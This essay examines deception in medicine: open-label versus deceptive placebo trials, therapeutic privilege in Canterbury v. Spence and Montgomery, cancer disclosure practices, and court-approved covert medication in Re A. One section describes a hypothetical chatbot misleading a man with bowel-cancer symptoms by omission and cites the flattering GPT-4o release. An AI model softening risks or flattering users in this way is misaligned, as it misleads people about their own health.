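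- She avoids using a placebo merely to placate a difficult patient, since reassurance and encouragement can have a similar effect.

Suppose a patient with insomnia agrees to try several pills over two months, knowing that one will be a placebo. Nobody deceives her while she is still wondering which one it is. If she becomes convinced that the placebo is a drug, as the doctor intends, he is deceiving her, but she agreed to that possibility. The AMA's general consent is a medical form of authorised deception.

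The AMA's rule has a gap, because it defines a placebo by what the individual doctor believes. A doctor who sincerely thinks vitamins cure tiredness is not prescribing a placebo, however poor the evidence, and one who only half believes it can give himself the benefit of the doubt. *Clinical Use of Placebos* (2012), an article in the Hastings Center Report, considers a stricter policy under which doctors would defer to the medical community's consensus about which treatments have a specific effect.

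### The irritable bowel trial of 2010

In *Effects of open-label placebos in clinical trials*, von Wernsdorff, Loef and colleagues (2021) trace the idea of honest placebos to 1965, when the researchers Park and Covi told patients that their pills were inert and the patients' symptoms still eased. But Park and Covi had no untreated group, so the patients might have improved anyway.

Kaptchuk and his colleagues added one. They recruited 80 people with irritable bowel syndrome, a chronic condition that causes abdominal pain and disturbed bowel habits, through advertisements for "a novel mind-body management study". Each patient met a doctor or nurse-practitioner, who explained that the placebo was an inactive substance, like a sugar pill, with no medication in it. The clinician then spent about 15 minutes on four points:

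1. The placebo effect is powerful.
2. The body can respond to a placebo automatically, as Pavlov's dogs salivated at the sound of a bell.
3. A positive attitude helps but isn't necessary.
4. Taking the pills faithfully is critical.

The clinician opened a sealed envelope only after this to find out which group the patient was in. The 37 patients in the placebo group took home a bottle labeled "placebo pills", with instructions to take two pills twice a day. The other 43 got no pills but had the same number of equally friendly visits. Patients in both groups could keep taking their usual medicines.

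After three weeks, the patients rated how their symptoms had changed on a scale from 1 (substantially worse) to 7 (substantially improved). The placebo group averaged 5.0 ("slightly improved") and the untreated group 3.9 (about no change). Adequate relief in the past week was reported by 59% of the placebo group and 35% of the untreated group. On a 500-point scale of symptom severity, the placebo group improved by 92 points and the untreated group by 46. Quality of life also improved more with the pills, but that difference could have been due to chance.

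Most patients seem to have understood what they were taking. Of the 29 who answered a question about what was in the pills, 22 wrote sugar, flour, calcium or nothing. Five didn't know, and one thought it might be a test medication.

The script was not entirely candid, however. Clinicians told patients that "rigorous clinical testing" had shown that placebos produce self-healing, but in most of that testing the patients did not know they were taking a placebo. Kaptchuk and colleagues cite a 2010 review of 202 trials that found little evidence that, in general, placebos help patients meaningfully more than no treatment does, though the effect was larger in the 28 trials designed to study placebos. Patients who heard only that the placebo effect is powerful were not told about the less favorable evidence.

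Later researchers have been more candid with participants. In a 2020 German trial that von Wernsdorff and colleagues describe, Pan and colleagues gave open placebos to women with menopausal hot flushes. They told the women that patients in earlier trials hadn't known whether they were getting a placebo, and that nobody knew whether an open one would reduce hot flushes. The women who took the pills still reported fewer or milder flushes than the untreated women, but they did not rate the flushes as any less of a problem.

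### Open against blinded placebos

The 2010 trial compared open-label placebos with no treatment. In *Open-label placebo vs double-blind placebo for irritable bowel syndrome* (2021), Anthony Lembo, Kaptchuk and colleagues added a double-blind group. They divided 262 adults about equally among three groups for six weeks. The first got a bottle labeled "open-label placebo". The second got a bottle labeled "double-blind placebo or peppermint oil", and neither the patients nor the research team knew which it contained. The third got no pills.

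Symptom severity fell by 90.6 points with the open placebo, 100.3 with the blinded placebo and 52.3 with no pills. About 70% of patients in each placebo group improved by at least 50 points, compared with 54% in the untreated group (Medical Xpress, 2021).

The blinded patients knew they might be taking a placebo, much like patients who have given the AMA's general consent. For irritable bowel syndrome, full honesty worked about as well as the limited concealment the AMA allows. But the trial didn't test the practice the 2006 protesters defended, in which a doctor lets a patient believe she is simply getting a medicine.

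The finding that the open placebo worked "about as well" as the blinded one is also imprecise. The two groups differed by 0.10 on Cohen's d, the measure of group differences mentioned with the Facebook study, and chance could easily explain that. But with about 87 patients in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anything from a small advantage for the open placebo to an advantage of about 0.4 for the blinded one. The open placebo's advantage over no pills was 0.43. The trial also lost many participants. *Genomic Effects Associated With Response to Placebo Treatment in a Randomized Trial*, a genetic study of the same patients, reports that 340 people entered, including a few who got real peppermint oil, and 242 finished with complete symptom scores.

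Under the trial's protocol, *Open-label versus double-blind placebo treatment in irritable bowel syndrome*, clinicians were also to tell the two groups different things. They were to tell the open-label patients about Pavlov's dogs, reassure them that doubts were normal and stress the importance of taking the pills faithfully. The blinded patients would hear instead that people had long used peppermint oil to soothe the gut. Some of the open placebo's success may come from the extra coaching, which makes the effect of honesty harder to isolate. This doesn't count against honest placebos as a treatment, since doctors can coach their patients too.

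Haas and colleagues interviewed some of the patients afterwards. Those in the blinded group were often "thrilled" or "very happy" with their assignment, while the open-label patients were more ambivalent, and several would have preferred the blinded group. Open-label patients were also less likely to credit the pills when they improved, and mentioned meeting the doctors, the connection between brain and gut, or paying more attention to their bodies. One open-label patient spoke of "taking what I thought was a medication", so a label on the bottle does not guarantee that a patient understands it.

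### The pooled results

Von Wernsdorff and colleagues combined 11 trials with 654 patients, who had conditions such as back pain, depression, hay fever and cancer-related fatigue. Patients given open placebos did better than those given no treatment or only their usual treatment, by 0.72 standard deviations, a medium to large effect. Without the four trials at high risk of bias, the effect fell to 0.49. Patients or their parents reported every outcome in the analysis.

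*Effects of open-label placebos across populations and outcomes* (Fendel, Tiersch and colleagues, 2025) pooled 60 trials with 4,648 people. It separated patients from healthy volunteers, and self-reports from objective outcomes such as physiological measurements and test performance.

| Trials pooled by Fendel and colleagues | Comparisons | Effect size | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
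| All | 63 | 0.35 | 0.26 to 0.44 |
| Patients | 24 | 0.47 | 0.36 to 0.57 |
| Healthy volunteers | 39 | 0.29 | 0.17 to 0.42 |
| Self-reported outcomes | 55 | 0.39 | 0.30 to 0.49 |
| Objective outcomes | 17 | 0.09 | −0.12 to 0.29 |

An effect of 0.47 means the average patient on an open placebo did better than about 68% of those without one. Patients may gain more than healthy volunteers because they have more room to improve and their trials lasted longer, 24 days on average compared with five or six.

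Fendel and colleagues found that open-label placebos had no reliable effect on objective outcomes. But only five of the 66 objective measures they extracted came from trials with patients, and the rest came from healthy people, so these results don't show whether the placebos change anything measurable in someone who is ill.

The estimated effect of open-label placebos on patients has shrunk as evidence has accumulated, from 0.88 in a 2017 analysis of five trials to 0.72 and then 0.47. Researchers tend to publish striking results first and disappointing ones later, and early trials are often less careful.

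### Why the effect may be smaller than it looks

Researchers can't hide from untreated patients that they aren't getting a pill. In the 2010 trial, patients in both groups heard for 15 minutes how powerful placebos are, and then about half learned that they wouldn't get one. Some may have been disappointed and rated their symptoms as worse because of it. When Kaptchuk and colleagues asked, 29 of the 38 untreated patients who answered said they weren't disappointed. This is somewhat reassuring, though patients who have just had three visits with a kind doctor may not want to complain.

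Politeness could also inflate the ratings of patients who did get pills. They knew which result the researchers hoped for, and the only measure was what they reported. In a 2010 trial, some children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder took an open placebo alongside a reduced dose of their medicine. Their parents, who knew about the placebo, reported better behavior than the parents of children on the reduced dose alone. Ratings from the teachers, who did not know, showed no significant difference. In a 2019 trial, back-pain patients on open placebos reported less pain, but their spines were no more mobile.

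Fendel and colleagues found an effect of 0.38 in trials whose instructions encouraged patients to expect a benefit and 0.11 in trials whose instructions did not, although the difference could be due to chance. In a small experiment reported in *Why do open-label placebos work?*, Schaefer, Sahin and Berstecher (2018) gave hay fever patients open placebos with or without an encouraging briefing, and the briefing had no effect on their symptoms. If encouragement does matter, it could change how patients feel or only how they answer questionnaires, and we couldn't tell which from self-reports.

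Most of the trials had fewer than 100 participants, and small trials tend to report larger effects. Fendel and colleagues rated only two of the 60 as having a low risk of bias, partly because bias is hard to avoid when patients know which group they are in and rate themselves. They also note that the same few research groups ran several of the trials, and call for studies by teams less attached to the idea.

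An asthma trial shows why relying on self-reports can be a safety problem as well as a statistical one. *Highlights from the 2013 Science of Placebo thematic workshop* describes how 46 patients received a real inhaler, a placebo inhaler, sham acupuncture and no treatment at different times. They reported about 50% relief with the real inhaler, 45% with the placebo inhaler and 21% with no treatment. Their lung function improved by 20.1% with the real inhaler and by about 7.5% with each of the others. These placebos were blinded, but an open-label placebo could also make patients with asthma feel better without improving their lungs, and they may then put off getting help.

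### Trials since 2024

Some newer trials are not included in the pooled analyses, and their results are mixed. In *Open-Label Placebos as Adjunct for the Preventive Treatment of Migraine* (2025), Kleine-Borgmann, Schmidt and colleagues gave 58 migraine patients open placebos on top of their usual treatment, while 62 others had usual treatment alone. Patients kept a diary, and the main outcome was the number of days per month with a moderate or severe headache. After three months, the median was six days with placebos and seven without, a difference that could easily be chance. In each group, 16 patients had at least halved their headache days.

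Yet 47% of the placebo group said they had improved overall, compared with 24% of the others, and they reported less disability from pain. The pills may have helped people live with headaches that were as frequent as before. Hope or gratitude may also have influenced answers to a general question about improvement more than entries in a daily diary. The placebo group also reported more side effects, with eight patients blaming symptoms such as dizziness or insomnia on their medication, compared with one in the other group.

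In *Effects of open-label placebos and self-monitoring in skin-picking disorder* (2025), Schienle, Wabnegger and Tanzmeister had 52 people record their symptoms in an app for two weeks with a daily placebo and two weeks without. Their scores on a symptom questionnaire improved in both periods. The daily ratings were only about 3% better with the placebo, which suggests that most of the improvement came from keeping track of the habit.

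Two trials did find effects on objective measures. *Open-label placebos reduce weight in obesity* (Schaefer, Kühnel and Enge, 2024) reported that open placebos helped people lose weight in a trial of 57 overweight patients who were also dieting and exercising. Taking two pills a day may simply have reminded them to keep to the diet. *Open-label placebos reduce hair cortisol concentrations and psychological distress* (Liedtke, Schaefer and Enge, 2026) studied 134 healthy students in the four weeks before an oral exam. The trial measured cortisol, a stress hormone, in the centimeter of hair closest to the scalp, which grows in about a month. Cortisol fell in the students taking open placebos compared with the untreated students, and the placebo group reported less distress.

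The hair cortisol result is better evidence of a bodily effect than a questionnaire would be, because participants can't lower their hair cortisol to please a researcher. But it comes from one trial of healthy students, and the untreated group knew it was missing out, which may itself have been mildly stressful. An independent team would need to repeat the result with patients.

### Whether the deception is necessary

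The necessity test binds psychologists doing research, not doctors treating patients, but it is fair to apply it to doctors too. Whether a doctor's deception passes depends on how much better a deceptive placebo works than an honest one. Almost all the open-label trials instead measured how much better an honest placebo works than nothing.

If open-label placebos relieve bowel symptoms and back pain, and deception adds little, then deceiving patients with those conditions is hard to justify, because doctors could get about the same benefit by telling the truth.

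The case that doctors don't need to deceive is weaker if open placebos have little real benefit. Patients may report improvement out of politeness, and control groups may report worse results because they are disappointed at getting no treatment. If these biases explain most of the benefit, doctors have no proven honest way to use placebos. But a doctor who wanted to deceive would still need evidence that deception works better, and trials of ordinary placebos also often rely on patients' own reports. A review of 158 trials with more than 10,000 patients found that ordinary placebos had an effect of only 0.23 standard deviations compared with no treatment. Von Wernsdorff and colleagues doubt that this figure is comparable with theirs, because the review included many conditions that nobody would expect a placebo to help. Still, if placebos do little however doctors present them, deceiving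 patients gains little and risks their trust.

There is some evidence that, in particular cases, deceptive placebos work and open ones don't. In a 2019 experiment by Barnes and colleagues, included in Fendel and colleagues' review, deceptive placebos reduced nausea from motion and open ones did not. Deceptive placebos can also have biological effects, such as releasing the body's own opioids, and there is much less evidence that open placebos do.

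A trial could settle the matter for a given condition by comparing three groups. Doctors would tell one group that the pill was a real drug, tell another that it was a placebo, and give the third nothing. The first two groups would need equal time and encouragement, and someone who didn't know which group each patient was in would have to measure the results, using objective outcomes wherever the condition allows. *Can an Open-Label Placebo Be as Effective as a Deceptive Placebo?* sets out a protocol for a direct comparison of this kind. To rule out a small advantage for deception, about 0.2 standard deviations, a trial would need roughly 400 patients in each group, more than four times as many as Lembo's trial had.

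A trial comparing open-label placebos with deceptive ones would have to deceive some patients to find out whether deception is necessary. Researchers could ask all the patients to authorise the deception beforehand. In Martin and Katz's pain experiment, doing this made little difference to the placebo effect.

Until someone runs that trial, the uncertainty counts against the doctor who wants to deceive, because she has to show that honesty would fail. She can't show this for irritable bowel syndrome, where the best available comparison found little difference between patients who knew they were taking a placebo and patients who didn't. The case for deception is stronger for motion sickness, but she can prescribe a real drug for that without misleading anybody.

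## The Montgomery case and doctors who withhold information for the patient's good

Doctors who passed off placebos as medicine believed that honesty would spoil the treatment, while others have withheld information because they thought the truth itself would injure the patient. Courts in several countries allow doctors to do this in the rare cases where disclosure would seriously harm the patient's health, an exception called therapeutic privilege. It has been hard to keep the exception from covering a much more common motive, the fear that a patient who knew the facts would refuse the treatment.

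### Canterbury v. Spence

In 1959 Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old typist at the FBI, had severe pain between his shoulder blades. A neurosurgeon, William Spence, recommended a laminectomy, an operation that removes the back part of a vertebra. When Canterbury's mother telephoned and asked whether the operation was serious, Spence said it was no more serious than any other. The day after surgery Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and a few hours later he was paralyzed from the waist down. Nine years later he still needed crutches.

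Spence testified that about 1% of laminectomies lead to paralysis. He thought it bad practice to tell patients about this risk, because knowing might put them off surgery they needed and might cause psychological reactions that would make the operation fail.

*Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), decided by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., became the leading American statement of both the duty to disclose and the privilege to withhold information. A doctor must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant. The doctor may withhold it if the news would leave the patient too ill or upset to decide rationally, would complicate or hinder treatment, or might cause psychological damage.

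The judges feared that a loose privilege to withhold information would "devour the disclosure rule itself", so they refused to let a doctor stay silent merely because the patient might turn down treatment he needs. That attitude, they wrote, "presumes instability or perversity for even the normal patient". Doctors must disclose so that patients can decide for themselves, and an exception for facts that might change their minds would excuse silence where the facts matter most. Milgram's experiment exposed the same weakness in the necessity test, which permits deception in research when the study cannot be done without it.

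The phrase "hinder the treatment" could allow doctors to withhold a risk to keep a patient from refusing, because refusing an operation hinders it. The privilege makes sense only if it covers patients who would panic too badly to weigh the risk, but not those who would weigh it and decline.

Spence's worry about psychological reactions did fit the privilege, but it was about patients in general. The judges required the doctor to produce evidence for the privilege, and nothing showed that Canterbury was fragile. Even if he had been, Spence could have told Canterbury's mother, particularly as her son was still legally a minor. The judges ordered a new trial.

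### Montgomery v Lanarkshire

The fear that patients would choose differently was also central to the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, who has diabetes and is just over five feet tall, was expecting her first baby in 1999. Diabetic women tend to have large babies with a lot of weight around the shoulders, which sometimes stick after the head has emerged. The risk of this complication, called shoulder dystocia, is 9–10% for a diabetic mother. Staff can usually free the baby, but the nerves of an arm are damaged in about one such case in 500, and fewer than one in 1,000 ends in cerebral palsy or death from lack of oxygen.

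Montgomery told her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, more than once that she was worried about the baby's size. McLellan did not mention shoulder dystocia. She decided against a further scan because she felt the earlier ones were making Montgomery anxious, and assured her that she could deliver vaginally and have a caesarean if difficulties arose. The prospect of a caesarean was poor reassurance about shoulder dystocia, because the baby's head is already out by the time the shoulders stick.

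The baby's shoulder got stuck, and McLellan needed 12 minutes to deliver him. He has cerebral palsy affecting all four limbs. A planned caesarean would have prevented his injuries.

McLellan testified that the risk of a grave injury was very small. She said that if she warned every diabetic patient, "then everyone would ask for a caesarean section", which she thought was not in mothers' interests.

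The Scottish courts ruled for the health board. They followed a 1985 decision under which a doctor had normally told a patient enough if a responsible body of doctors would have said no more. They considered the tiny risk of grave injury rather than the 9–10% risk of dystocia. They also held that a doctor must answer specific questions about risk, but that Montgomery had expressed only a general worry.

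In Montgomery, the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about any material risk and any reasonable alternative treatment. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to think it significant, or if the doctor should know that this patient would. The judges reasoned that identifying the risks takes medical expertise, but deciding whether the patient should hear about them does not, since she may care about things that have nothing to do with medicine. They also thought that the old test, which they rejected, let disclosure depend on how much respect a group of doctors had for patients.

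The judges kept one narrow exception, which lets a doctor withhold a risk if he reasonably considers that disclosing it would be "seriously detrimental to the patient's health". He may not use it to stop a patient from making a choice he thinks is bad for her, so McLellan could not rely on it. Her own evidence that women would choose a caesarean if they knew of the risk helped to show that the risk was material. The judges said she should have explained why she thought a vaginal birth was better and left the decision to Montgomery.

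The judges saw no need to define the exception further, so a British doctor still doesn't know how likely or how severe the harm must be.

### The American Medical Association's rule

The AMA has gone further than either court. Its Opinion 2.1.3 calls it unacceptable to withhold information without the patient's knowledge or consent, except in an emergency when the patient can't make a decision, and the doctor must then explain once the emergency is over. (Patients who lack mental capacity for longer come under other rules.)

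Doctors should ask patients how much they want to know, preferably before there is any news, and respect a genuine request not to be told or to have a relative told instead. They may spread bad news over several conversations. A doctor who is thinking of delaying disclosure should consult the family, colleagues or an ethics committee, keep checking on the patient, and follow a definite plan for eventually telling them.

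The AMA's code once had its own version of the privilege, which let doctors withhold risks when disclosing them posed an immediate and serious psychological threat. According to the background reports in the AMA's *Withholding Information from Patients* (2022), its ethics council proposed deleting that exception in 2006. The council wrote that doctors should never withhold information permanently, and should not delay disclosing it merely to prevent a refusal or to keep up a patient's hope. Many doctors have said they kept silent, especially about cancer, to preserve hope.

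### What doctors told cancer patients

In 1961 the psychiatrist Donald Oken reported a survey of 219 Chicago doctors, of whom 90% generally did not tell patients that they had cancer. *The attitude towards disclosure of bad news to cancer patients*, an article on Saudi practice that reviews the Western history, reports that in polls from 1948 to 1962, 60% to 64% of Americans gave a clear yes when asked whether a doctor should tell. Doctors who told almost nobody were therefore going against what most people said they wanted, although the article describes the attitudes of the public and the doctors as not so different.

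Novack, Plumer and colleagues gave Oken's questionnaire to 699 staff at a university hospital in 1977 (*Changes in Physicians' Attitudes Toward Telling the Cancer Patient*, 1979). Of the 264 who replied, 97% preferred to tell patients they had cancer. Those who favored openness may have been more likely to reply, and a university hospital is not typical, but neither problem could explain such a large change from Oken's results.

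In both surveys the doctors said clinical experience was the main basis for their policy, although the policies were opposite. Novack and colleagues concluded that doctors were still relying on emotional conviction instead of good studies. A doctor who never tells patients never sees how they cope with knowing, so he can't learn from experience whether his policy is wrong.

Doctors' candor about the diagnosis did not extend to how long the patient had left. UChicago Medicine's *Few physicians share prognosis with dying cancer patients* describes a survey of 258 Chicago-area doctors, who were asked what they would say if patients they had sent to hospice care in 1996 insisted on an estimate. The doctors would have given their honest best guess to 37% of the 326 patients and no estimate to 23%. They would have given the other 40% an estimate they knew was wrong, usually one that was too long.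 Therapeutic privilege has never clearly covered lying in answer to a direct question.

### Whether the truth harms patients

The AMA's council admitted in 2006 that little was known about how much alarming news harms patients. Researchers can hardly keep randomly chosen cancer patients uninformed, so they mostly compare patients who know about their illness with patients who don't.

In Asia, where many patients don't know their diagnosis, the results conflict. *Quality of life of cancer patients at palliative care units*, a systematic review, covers five Asian studies, in most of which between 17.5% and 50% of patients knew they had cancer. Three found that unaware patients felt or functioned better, while South Korean research found the opposite. *Conspiracy of Silence in Head and Neck Cancer Diagnosis*, a 2024 review, reports that depressive symptoms rose after patients learned their diagnosis,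 but also that informed and uninformed patients did not differ significantly. Bad news evidently upsets people, but there is little sign of the serious damage to health that the privilege requires.

Some studies point the other way. In *I want to live, but …*, a study of Indians with advanced cancer, knowing the disease was at a late stage did not reduce the desire to live. *Knowledge of a cancer diagnosis is a protective factor* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) found that breast cancer patients in Shanghai who knew their diagnosis survived longer. None of these comparisons is very reliable, because families may hide the truth from relatives who are already older, sicker or more anxious.

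In China, the family often decides whether a patient hears bad news, and concealment remains common. Most of the clinicians in *The Harms of Family-Oriented Informed Consent in Clinical Practice*, a 2025 study in two northern cities, would tell the family first and keep the news from the patient if they were unsure what the family wanted. One clinician asked patients to sit where they couldn't hear. Relatives in *Family Disclosure of a Cancer Diagnosis to Patients* (2026) described how hard it became to explain new treatments as the disease progressed. Patients who work out the diagnosis alone have no one to explain it to them.

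About half the doctors in *Truth-telling and doctor-assisted death as perceived by Israeli physicians* opposed telling patients the full truth about a poor prognosis, even though a 1996 law required disclosure.

Patients differ in what they want to know. In *Disclosure of gynecological cancer diagnosis*, a 2026 study in an Islamic setting, 84.2% of patients thought doctors should reveal a cancer diagnosis, but only 36.3% thought they should reveal a poor prognosis. Only 6.7% of health workers agreed that a poor prognosis should be revealed, so many of them would have withheld it from patients who wanted to hear it. Doctors surveyed in *Truth Telling and Treatment Strategies in End-of-Life Care* also underestimated how much patients wanted to know. Among these doctors, 20.9% thought their patients wanted to hear only about curable conditions, but only 5.7% of patients said so. Doctors can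 avoid this error by asking each patient what they want to know.

### Whether to keep the privilege

The legal scholar Hadskis (2018), in *A Critique of Canadian Jurisprudence on the Therapeutic Privilege Exception*, would allow the privilege in truly exceptional cases. He would require a significant likelihood of substantial and prolonged harm, and would let doctors withhold information only as a last resort. He would never count the chance that the patient will refuse treatment as a reason to withhold information.

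One of his cases shows what a good use might look like. A Canadian radiologist did not tell a patient that the dye for a scan kills between one person in 40,000 and one in 100,000. The Canadian Association of Radiologists believed at the time that anxiety made a reaction more likely. If that was right, the warning would have increased the danger it described, and silence would have protected the patient from the warning and not from his own decision. (The patient died of an allergic reaction, and in 1991 the judge held that Canadian law had no such privilege.)

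The public may also be less opposed to doctors' discretion than lawyers are. Miyata, Tachimori and colleagues surveyed Tokyo voters for *Disclosure of cancer diagnosis and prognosis* (2004) and found that 69.6% of those who wanted to hear their full diagnosis without delay would still accept the doctor's discretion.

However, the privilege tends to expand. Canada's Supreme Court mentioned it in 1980 for patients unable to cope with the facts. Within a year, an Ontario appeals court had restated it to include a patient's "apprehension and reluctance" about surgery, a reason for withholding information that the American judges had excluded. Hadskis found ten later Canadian cases that discussed the privilege. In two of them, judges accepted it without asking how likely or serious the harm from disclosure would have been.

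In one case, an anesthetist saw that a woman about to have a caesarean was very anxious. He did not tell her that there was a 10% chance she would need a general anesthetic, or that about one woman in 1,000 is awake and in pain under it. She was given a general anesthetic and was awake under it, in agony and unable to tell anyone.

Doctors also have other ways to handle most of the cases that seem to need the privilege. The law already excuses them from disclosure in emergencies, and patients may choose not to know. A short delay, on the AMA's terms, can get someone through a crisis. Even the radiologist could have said that the dye carried a rare but serious risk and asked whether the patient wanted the details. The remaining cases involve competent adults who want the facts but whose doctors have decided to withhold them. Abolishing the privilege for these patients looks like the better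 choice, because a patient who learns of a surgical risk after the operation can no longer refuse it.

### A chatbot that softens a diagnosis

Many people now describe their symptoms to a chatbot before they see a doctor. Suppose a 60-year-old man tells one that he has blood in his stool and has been losing weight. Bowel cancer is one of the more likely serious explanations, but the chatbot replies that hemorrhoids are very common and that he might mention his symptoms at his next checkup. Both statements are reasonable, and together they give him a false sense of safety.

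Under OpenAI's policy, this counts as misleading him if the omission is deliberate. In the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, the company told them not to mislead users by default, including by deliberately leaving out information that would materially change their understanding. This standard is close to the test of material risk in Montgomery.

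A chatbot can soften bad news without anyone deciding that it should. OpenAI trained the flattering version of GPT-4o that it released in April 2025 partly on users' ratings, and a frightened person may well rate reassurance higher than a warning.

When a company does decide, its reason matters. A health insurer might tell its chatbot not to mention cancer because customers would then demand scans. McLellan made the same argument about caesareans, and it fails here for the same reason. The judges in Montgomery said their ruling was relevant to other healthcare providers as well as doctors, though the case did not involve software.

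Ordinary distress was never enough to justify therapeutic privilege, which requires a medical judgment that the facts would seriously harm the particular patient, so a company can't invoke it just to spare people distress. A chatbot usually has only what the user has typed, and it can't examine him or ask a colleague. He may also close the window and never return, so nobody can carry out the plan for later disclosure that the AMA requires. Chatbots should therefore have no therapeutic privilege.

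The chatbot can still be tactful. It could say that some of the possible causes are serious and ask whether he wants to go through them. If he says no, which the law allows, the chatbot can still tell him to see a doctor this week. It also doesn't have to list every rare disease that causes bleeding, since the judges in Montgomery warned against bombarding patients with information they can't use. A chatbot that openly declines to discuss diagnoses deceives nobody, but it too should tell him that these symptoms need prompt attention.

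The hardest case is someone who says he will kill himself if he has cancer. A doctor might withhold the diagnosis for an evening while she stays with him and finds help. A chatbot might have to withhold it too, but it can't stay with him in the same way, so its priority should be to get him to someone who can.

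## The Re A case and medicine given secretly under a court order

Nadine Montgomery could decide for herself how to give birth, so the law required her doctor to tell her the risks. Some patients can't make such decisions. A man with dementia may refuse his heart tablets because he is sure he is 30 and healthy, and in England the law may then allow his carers to crush the tablets into his porridge. In *Re A*, an unusually well-documented case, care home staff secretly gave a young woman hormones for about three and a half years with a court's approval. The treatment worked, but nobody had planned how the secrecy would end.

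### The ordinary rules

An adult with mental capacity, the legal ability to make a particular decision, may refuse any medicine, even if her doctor thinks that unwise. *Covert medication of persons lacking capacity* (Weereratne, 2023), a barrister's guide, explains that medicating someone without consent is a form of assault and seriously interferes with her right to a private life. Doing so needs a strict justification, which the Mental Capacity Act 2005 can provide if she lacks capacity and the treatment is in her best interests.

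England's care regulator, the Care Quality Commission, expects hidden medicine to be appropriate only if the person actively refuses it, can't understand the consequences of refusing, and needs it for her health and wellbeing. Together with guidelines from NICE, the body that advises the health service on treatment, this gives carers roughly the following procedure:

1. They assess whether she has the capacity to make this decision.
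2. They try less restrictive options first, such as a different medicine or another way of giving it.
3. Health professionals and family members meet to decide whether hiding the medicine is in her best interests, unless the need is urgent.
4. They record the decision in a written plan, which says how they will review it.
5. If the people at the meeting disagree, they apply to the Court of Protection, which makes decisions for adults who lack capacity.

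Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Covert medication and deprivation of liberty* describes a care home that did very little of this, in the 2016 case *AG v BMBC*. The home secretly gave a 92-year-old woman with dementia a sedative, promethazine, and later switched to diazepam. No relative, social worker or representative seems to have helped make the decision, and nobody properly reviewed it. The secret medication came to light only because of a court challenge to her detention in the home. She appears to have come to no harm.

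District Judge Bellamy said that staff must fully consult the family and health professionals, and must review the arrangement whenever they change a hidden drug. If the official authorisation to detain someone lasts more than six months, he wanted regular, possibly monthly, reviews of that person's care plan.

That advice depends on the detention safeguards. The International Bar Association's *Rule of law* explains that these gave each resident two independent assessors, a representative and a route to court. In June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled its 2014 decision on who counts as deprived of liberty, as Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *AGNI resources* reports, which alarmed disability charities. If fewer care home residents now qualify for the safeguards, fewer outsiders will read the care plans that might reveal a hidden sedative.

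### Hiding the treatment from A and her mother

Under the ordinary rules, the family acts as a check on the professionals, but in *Re A* the professionals thought the main obstacle to the patient's treatment was her mother.

According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Re A (Covert Medication)* (2024), the woman known as A was born in 1998 and grew up alone with her mother, who taught her at home. She has a mild learning disability, Asperger's syndrome and epilepsy. Her ovaries do not produce enough hormones, so at 18 she had not gone through puberty. Hormone tablets would correct this, but A refused them, and her mother said the choice was A's.

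The local council went to court in 2018. For a year, its staff and the hospital tried to persuade A and her mother to agree to treatment while A was still at home. In April 2019 Judge Moir moved A to a care home, hoping that she would accept treatment away from her mother, who the judge found had failed to encourage it or had actively discouraged it. A kept refusing. She also stopped washing properly and spent more and more time in her room. In June 2020 the court suspended all contact between A and her mother, but A still refused.

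The hospital then asked for permission to hide the tablets in her food. In her September decision, *A Local Authority v A & Ors* (2020), Judge Moir of the Court of Protection explained that she had not told the mother about the hearing because she was satisfied that the mother would try to warn A, which would defeat the plan. A lawyer for the hospital also called the suspension of contact a "golden opportunity", because the mother would not be there to notice her daughter's body changing.

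A's hormone specialist, Dr X, said that treatment should have started five years earlier and that without it A faced brittle bones, heart disease and probably an early death. Judge Moir concluded that hiding the tablets was the only way left to give them.

From December 2020, care home staff offered A a tablet every day, and when she turned it down, they crushed it into her food. If she had accepted, the secrecy would have ended at once. But the offers also led her to believe that the staff were respecting her refusals. Martin (2024), a clinical psychologist who has followed the case for the Open Justice Court of Protection Project, a group that observes hearings, calls this another layer of deception. She wonders whether it would have been better never to offer A a choice.

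### A secret that got harder to end

In April 2022 the mother applied to have A home. The court had removed A mainly so that she could get the hormones, but the mother didn't know that A was getting them. By then A had gone through puberty, and in June her doctors switched her to a maintenance dose that she would ideally take for life.

Judge Moir retired that summer and Mr Justice Poole took over. On September 15, 2022, he held a closed hearing, which excludes a party and her lawyers. He wrote that the original decision had been sound, but that "the very success" of the treatment had created the problem of how to end the secrecy. The benefits of continuing were now smaller, and A was more likely to ask why her body had changed. He ruled that staff should continue the treatment for now, because stopping suddenly could do harm, but that the mother must know.

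Five days later the judge told the mother in open court. The Open Justice Court of Protection Project's *I have to tell you something* (2022) takes its title from his warning that the news might come as a shock. According to CASCAIDr's *A (Covert Medication)* (2023), a legal charity's summary, the mother said she was pleased that A had gone through puberty and offered to encourage A to take the tablets. She also dropped her request for A to return home immediately. The judge ordered her not to tell A about the secret medication.

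He also told the council and the hospital to produce a plan by late October for moving A to open treatment and for telling her what had happened. They never did. The council later told the Court of Appeal that this was because the professionals caring for A did not think stopping the hidden treatment was in her best interests. They tried persuasion instead. In early 2023 they told A that she had gone through puberty, but not why, and she went on refusing the tablets.

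In March 2024 Poole ruled that the hidden medication must end, that A must be told about it, and that she should go home whether or not she agreed to take the hormones. Dr X had said that telling her would be like stepping on a landmine when there might be a way through the minefield. Poole thought there was no safe way through, since all it would take for A to find out was "for one person to make one mistake on one day". If she was likely to find out anyway, he thought it would be better for her to hear it in a managed way. He also thought honesty gave the best chance of persuading her to take the hormones, although he doubted it would work.

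The council appealed, and so did the Official Solicitor, a public lawyer representing A. The hospital supported them. In May 2024 the Court of Appeal upheld the decision, though it said Poole should have warned the parties that he was considering an outcome none of them had proposed.

### Telling her

At a hearing in June 2024, which Martin observed, the judge settled how to tell A. She has a short attention span, so he spread the news over several days:

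- On day 1, she would learn that she was going home after some further discussions. Her mother would take part.
- On day 2, council staff would tell her about the court's decisions and the hidden tablets, after that day's dose, and promise that there would be no more.
- On day 3, she could ask questions.
- On day 4, she would go home.

The judge also offered to write to A, explaining that the court had made the decisions, not her mother or her doctors, and that her mother regretted discouraging her from taking the hormones. The letter would also explain why taking them now would be good for her. The hospital's lawyer wanted it to tell A to listen to the doctors too, which Martin found a curious request because A was about to learn that people had been crushing pills into her food. After the staff had spoken to A, her mother could talk to her in private.

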